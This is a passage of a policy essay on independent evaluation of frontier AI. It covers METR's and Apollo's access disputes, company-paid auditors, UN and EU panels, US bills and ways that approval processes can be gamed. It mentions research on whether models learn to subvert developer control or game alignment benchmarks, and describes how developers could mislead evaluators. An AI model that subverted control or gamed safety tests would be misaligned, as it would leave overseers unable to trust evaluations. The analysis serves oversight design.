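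According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. A private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but the choice between them would matter greatly under a rule that took effect at two.

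METR's own benchmark analysis found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Without falsifying anything, a developer who wanted to stay below a legal threshold of two could choose an analysis near the bottom of that range, and an opponent could choose one near the top.

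METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Heavy redaction isn't inevitable either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

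Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges wrote this before the October terms and the November reports. METR's public disagreement is some evidence that the ties haven't silenced it, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

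### The dispute over Apollo's access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Researchers told NPR that the November programme fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

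Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. The team will study whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

By early December Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026), the limits on access might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against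 users or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI narrowed the scope to hide a problem. Security concerns, cost or a badly drafted agreement could also explain the narrower scope. The public knows about the dispute because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work.

Another of Apollo's terms bars it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined. The rule protects staff from having a casual remark treated as company policy. But some of the best evidence against the tobacco companies was what employees told each other, which the companies would have been very unlikely to confirm.

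If a government used embedded evaluators like these to certify AI systems, a developer could get a false approval by choosing what they examine. Suppose it trained a model in ten stages, and one of them taught the model to deceive. An evaluator who sees one stage chosen at random has a 90% chance of missing the problem. A developer who knows which stage went wrong can ensure the evaluator misses it by choosing a different one. The evaluator would truthfully report no sign of deception in that stage, and the developer would quote the report without mentioning that it covered only one stage.

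If the default was to wait, the same narrow access could also lead to a false refusal, because an evaluator who cannot see enough to reach a conclusion cannot approve even a safe system. The developer would normally avoid this by allowing more access, but a rival or campaigner could press for a requirement that no company could safely meet, such as giving outside groups copies of the model's weights. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which Anthropic has approached about evaluation work, says that reproducing a test may require access to the weights, so it would be hard to tell an honest demand for rigour from an attempt to block approval.

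### Auditors whom the companies hire

In September 2026 six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its four layers are controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

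Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. If both dates hold, each company will choose its auditor a month before the standards are set.

Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture to try to break the safeguards on its newest models and assess the models' alignment, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic pays for the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic as both a supplier and a customer. When it announced the agreement, Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither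 existed yet.

Letting a company pick and pay its judge is close to the arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. A developer seeking a false approval could ask several auditors how they would conduct the work and hire the least demanding. With only six companies in the market, an auditor that failed one would risk its reputation with the other five. This is a prediction from the incentives. No auditor has yet reported under the Accord, so there is no evidence that any has softened a finding.

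A false refusal is harder to arrange, because a bad audit does not legally stop a release. It would become possible if Congress made a clean audit a condition of release, and the Accord allows for later legislation. A leading company could lobby for standards modelled on its own controls. If it succeeded, a smaller firm whose system was just as safe would fail the audit because it managed the risk differently.

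Even an honest auditor may have little to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned in training to game it. An auditor can still confirm that a company followed its own procedures, but this doesn't show that the system is safe, just as confirming that the heart-drug trials counted extra heartbeats correctly would not have shown that the drugs were safe.

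### The UN panel and the Oxford design

The UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under its resolution, the Secretary-General recommends 40 experts after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel first met in March 2026. It writes scientific assessments and does not tell governments what to do, so it cannot certify an AI system.

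Because the Secretary-General draws up the list, a government or company that wanted friendly members would probably lobby that office. The cap on nationality limits what one country can gain this way, but it also limits the United States, where many of the leading researchers work, to two seats. The conflict rule relies on disclosure, and experiments suggest that readers who are told about a conflict of interest don't correctly discount what the conflicted person says.

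Before the resolution passed, researchers at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative proposed a different design. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would have 15 to 20 independent experts draft an annual report and a council of 40 governments approve it. The council would aim for consensus but could approve the report by a two-thirds vote. The experts' wording would stand unless two thirds of the council voted to change it, and any government could record its dissent in a footnote.

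This would avoid the Rotterdam Convention's main weakness, since no single country could stop a report. Morse and colleagues also argue that governments are more likely to act on a report they have approved. But government approval also lets politicians rewrite the science. If all 40 governments voted, 27 could amend any sentence and 14 could block the report.

Suppose a treaty used this report to decide whether a type of AI system could go ahead. If the experts found it dangerous, a developer's allies would need 27 governments to change that finding. Softening "is dangerous" to "may present risks under some conditions" might be enough to let the system through. If the experts found it safe, 14 governments could cause a false refusal by withholding approval of the report, whatever their reasons. Making the experts' text the default doesn't prevent this, because the report as a whole still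 needs two-thirds approval.

The expert groups are also vulnerable because they would decide by consensus. Each working group of 15 to 20 could include up to three people with ties to industry or campaign groups. They would make up at most a fifth of the group, but any one of them could hold up a report. Morse and colleagues would reduce that risk by having the experts include every credible position. Someone would then have to decide which positions were credible, and manufactured doubt is designed to look credible.

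The main expert committee would exclude current employees of industry or government and anyone who earned substantial consulting fees from either. Former employees could serve, which would keep a good deal of expertise, but a company could encourage a trusted employee to resign in time for the next open call.

Under the proposal, an industry advisory council could add a dissenting footnote only if all its members agreed, while any government could add one alone. A company that wanted its doubts published would therefore do better to persuade one friendly government than to persuade its competitors.

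### Europe's panel and its standards committees

The European Union's AI Act created a scientific panel to advise on general-purpose AI models. The European Commission selects its members, who must be independent of AI providers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, it can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", and the Commission then decides what to do.

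In this case a developer would benefit from inaction, because the model stays on the market unless the Commission acts. The Commission could allow this by choosing experts who require a very high standard of proof, or by ignoring their alerts. Blocking a safe model would be harder, because an opponent would need the panel to raise an alert and the Commission to act on it. There is no evidence that anyone has tried either.

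The standards committees may matter more. Under the Act, a company that follows an official European standard for high-risk AI is legally presumed to have met the requirements the standard covers. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, counted 143 members on the main committee, 55% of whom worked for companies or consultancies.

That majority gives companies an opportunity to influence the standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is biased. Companies employ many of the people who know how the systems work and, unlike most universities and charities, can pay staff to sit through years of drafting. The committee's membership would therefore lean towards industry even if nobody had tried to stack it.

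A committee could cause false approvals by writing a standard that requires documents about safety but no safety tests. Inspectors could then apply the standard honestly and still pass a dangerous system. The committee could cause false refusals by requiring a method that only the largest firms can afford, as in Huber's example of the pesticide that never reached an agency. Large firms might like both requirements, since they could easily produce the documents and the cost of the method would keep out competitors.

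### Bills before Congress and a draft treaty

Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law, would let the government block dangerous AI models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with that power, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The other two are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

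Government evaluators with a legal right of entry would not need an invitation, as METR and Apollo do. But the Commerce Department also exists to promote American business, and the president can fire its leaders. Under the MONITOR Act, a president who wanted to beat China could install a regulator who approved everything, and a president hostile to a company could have its application examined indefinitely. Binding standards would help in both cases because a court could check the regulator's decisions against them, but they would also leave the regulator less free to respond to new dangers.

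Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty whose executive council would begin with two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree whether the council decided by simple majority, two thirds or unanimity. If the council votes on lifting the halt, either member could cause a false refusal by voting no, perhaps because its rival would benefit more from restarting. A false approval would need both votes, but the two might agree for reasons other than safety, for instance as part of a trade deal.

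If the council added a third member and decided by majority rule, any two members could lift the halt over the third's objection, so the United States or China could lose its veto. Both would therefore have a reason to keep the council small or to insist on unanimity as it grew.

### Safeguards and ways round them

Central payment and random assignment have the strongest supporting evidence because the Gujarat trial tested them, though only together with other changes. Anthropic says it favours pooled funding and aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

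Paying evaluators from a central fund would not make them fully independent. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI decides what Transluce may see, and the two intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, whoever pays it. A legal right of access would deal with that problem, but the fund would still need protection from a legislature that wanted to weaken the evaluators or stop approvals.

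Anthropic and OpenAI have named six evaluators between them, too few and too specialised for random assignment to change much. Goodfire studies models' inner workings, for example, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. Developers can also shrink the pool by hiring evaluators' staff or buying the organisations outright. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, according to a news report that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire declined. The report doesn't mention any wish to influence evaluations, but a purchase would have removed an outside evaluator.

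Drawing individual experts is easier than drawing organisations, but someone has to screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Suppose a regulator draws a panel of nine from a pool of 60, half of whom believe a system is safe, and requires six votes for approval.

| Who is in the pool | Chance that the panel approves |
|---|---|
| All 60 | 24% |
| Ten doubters removed as security risks | 48% |
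| Ten supporters removed for conflicts of interest | 8% |

Removing ten people from the pool can double the chance of approval or cut it by two thirds, depending on which ten, even though the draw is fair. The developer should therefore have no say in the screening, and the regulator should publish how many people it excluded and why. Publishing their names would make abuse easier to detect, but it could harm people the regulator excluded by mistake.

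Registering tests in advance would make it harder to run twenty and report only the seven that went well. It could also prevent some disputes about scope. If Apollo and OpenAI had published a list of the models and training stages to be examined, outsiders could now check which of them was right. But registration would reduce flexibility. METR's agreement with OpenAI lets METR revise its searches and experiments as it works, which is sensible when nobody knows what a failure will look like. An evaluator could register the core tests and label everything else as exploratory.

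A developer could game registration by training its model on the registered tests. Evaluators could prevent this by depositing the tests with the regulator under seal and publishing them afterwards. A developer could also test the model privately until it was ready to pass, then register. Registration can't stop that unless the developer must keep a complete log of its own testing and an inspector checks the log against the company's computing records.

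If developers had to publish failed evaluations, a panel would see the tests they would prefer to hide. Opponents could also publicise isolated failures, so regulators should require the number of passes beside each one. Some failures can't be published in full without teaching people how to misuse the system, so a developer could claim that an embarrassing result was too dangerous to publish. An independent official could review such claims, but that official could also be captured. Transluce's agreement has a larger gap, because it doesn't allow Transluce to publish anything about internal-only models, however they perform. The oversight committee will see the complete findings, but it is part of OpenAI's structure.

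If dissenters had to give reasons, others could test their objections. The METR team reported that it was not unanimous about how much Anthropic had accelerated, which gave readers useful information about the uncertainty. A hired dissenter can also write a plausible objection, especially with help from a language model. The regulator could ask each dissenter what evidence would change their mind, then look for it. But an honest dissenter who relies on redacted evidence may be unable to explain their objection in public. Unless the regulator can read the redacted material, requiring reasons would penalise the people who had seen the most evidence.

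Fixed terms protect a judge from dismissal after an unwelcome finding, but a judge who wants another term has to please whoever grants it. Morse and colleagues propose renewable two-year terms, so nearly every expert would face this pressure within two years. A single term of five or six years would remove it, but would also keep a captured member in place longer and let expertise go stale in a fast-moving field. A single term also wouldn't stop a judge from hoping for a job at an AI company afterwards. OpenAI's protocol includes cooling-off periods for this reason, but long ones discourage good candidates because AI companies are among their main employers.

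Expiry dates on approvals would have given the Ethyl Corporation a reason to press for a public study, but they work poorly if a review takes longer than the approval lasts. METR's review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. A three-month approval would have expired before such a review was finished, and anyone able to slow it could have kept a safe system off the market.

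A regulator could extend an approval during a review, but the developer could then keep its approval longer by delaying the review, for instance by answering requests for access slowly. It would be better to extend the approval only when the evaluator or the regulator had caused the delay. To show who caused it, someone would have to keep a dated record of every request and reply, much as Transluce plans to report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Even after an approval expires, a regulator cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.
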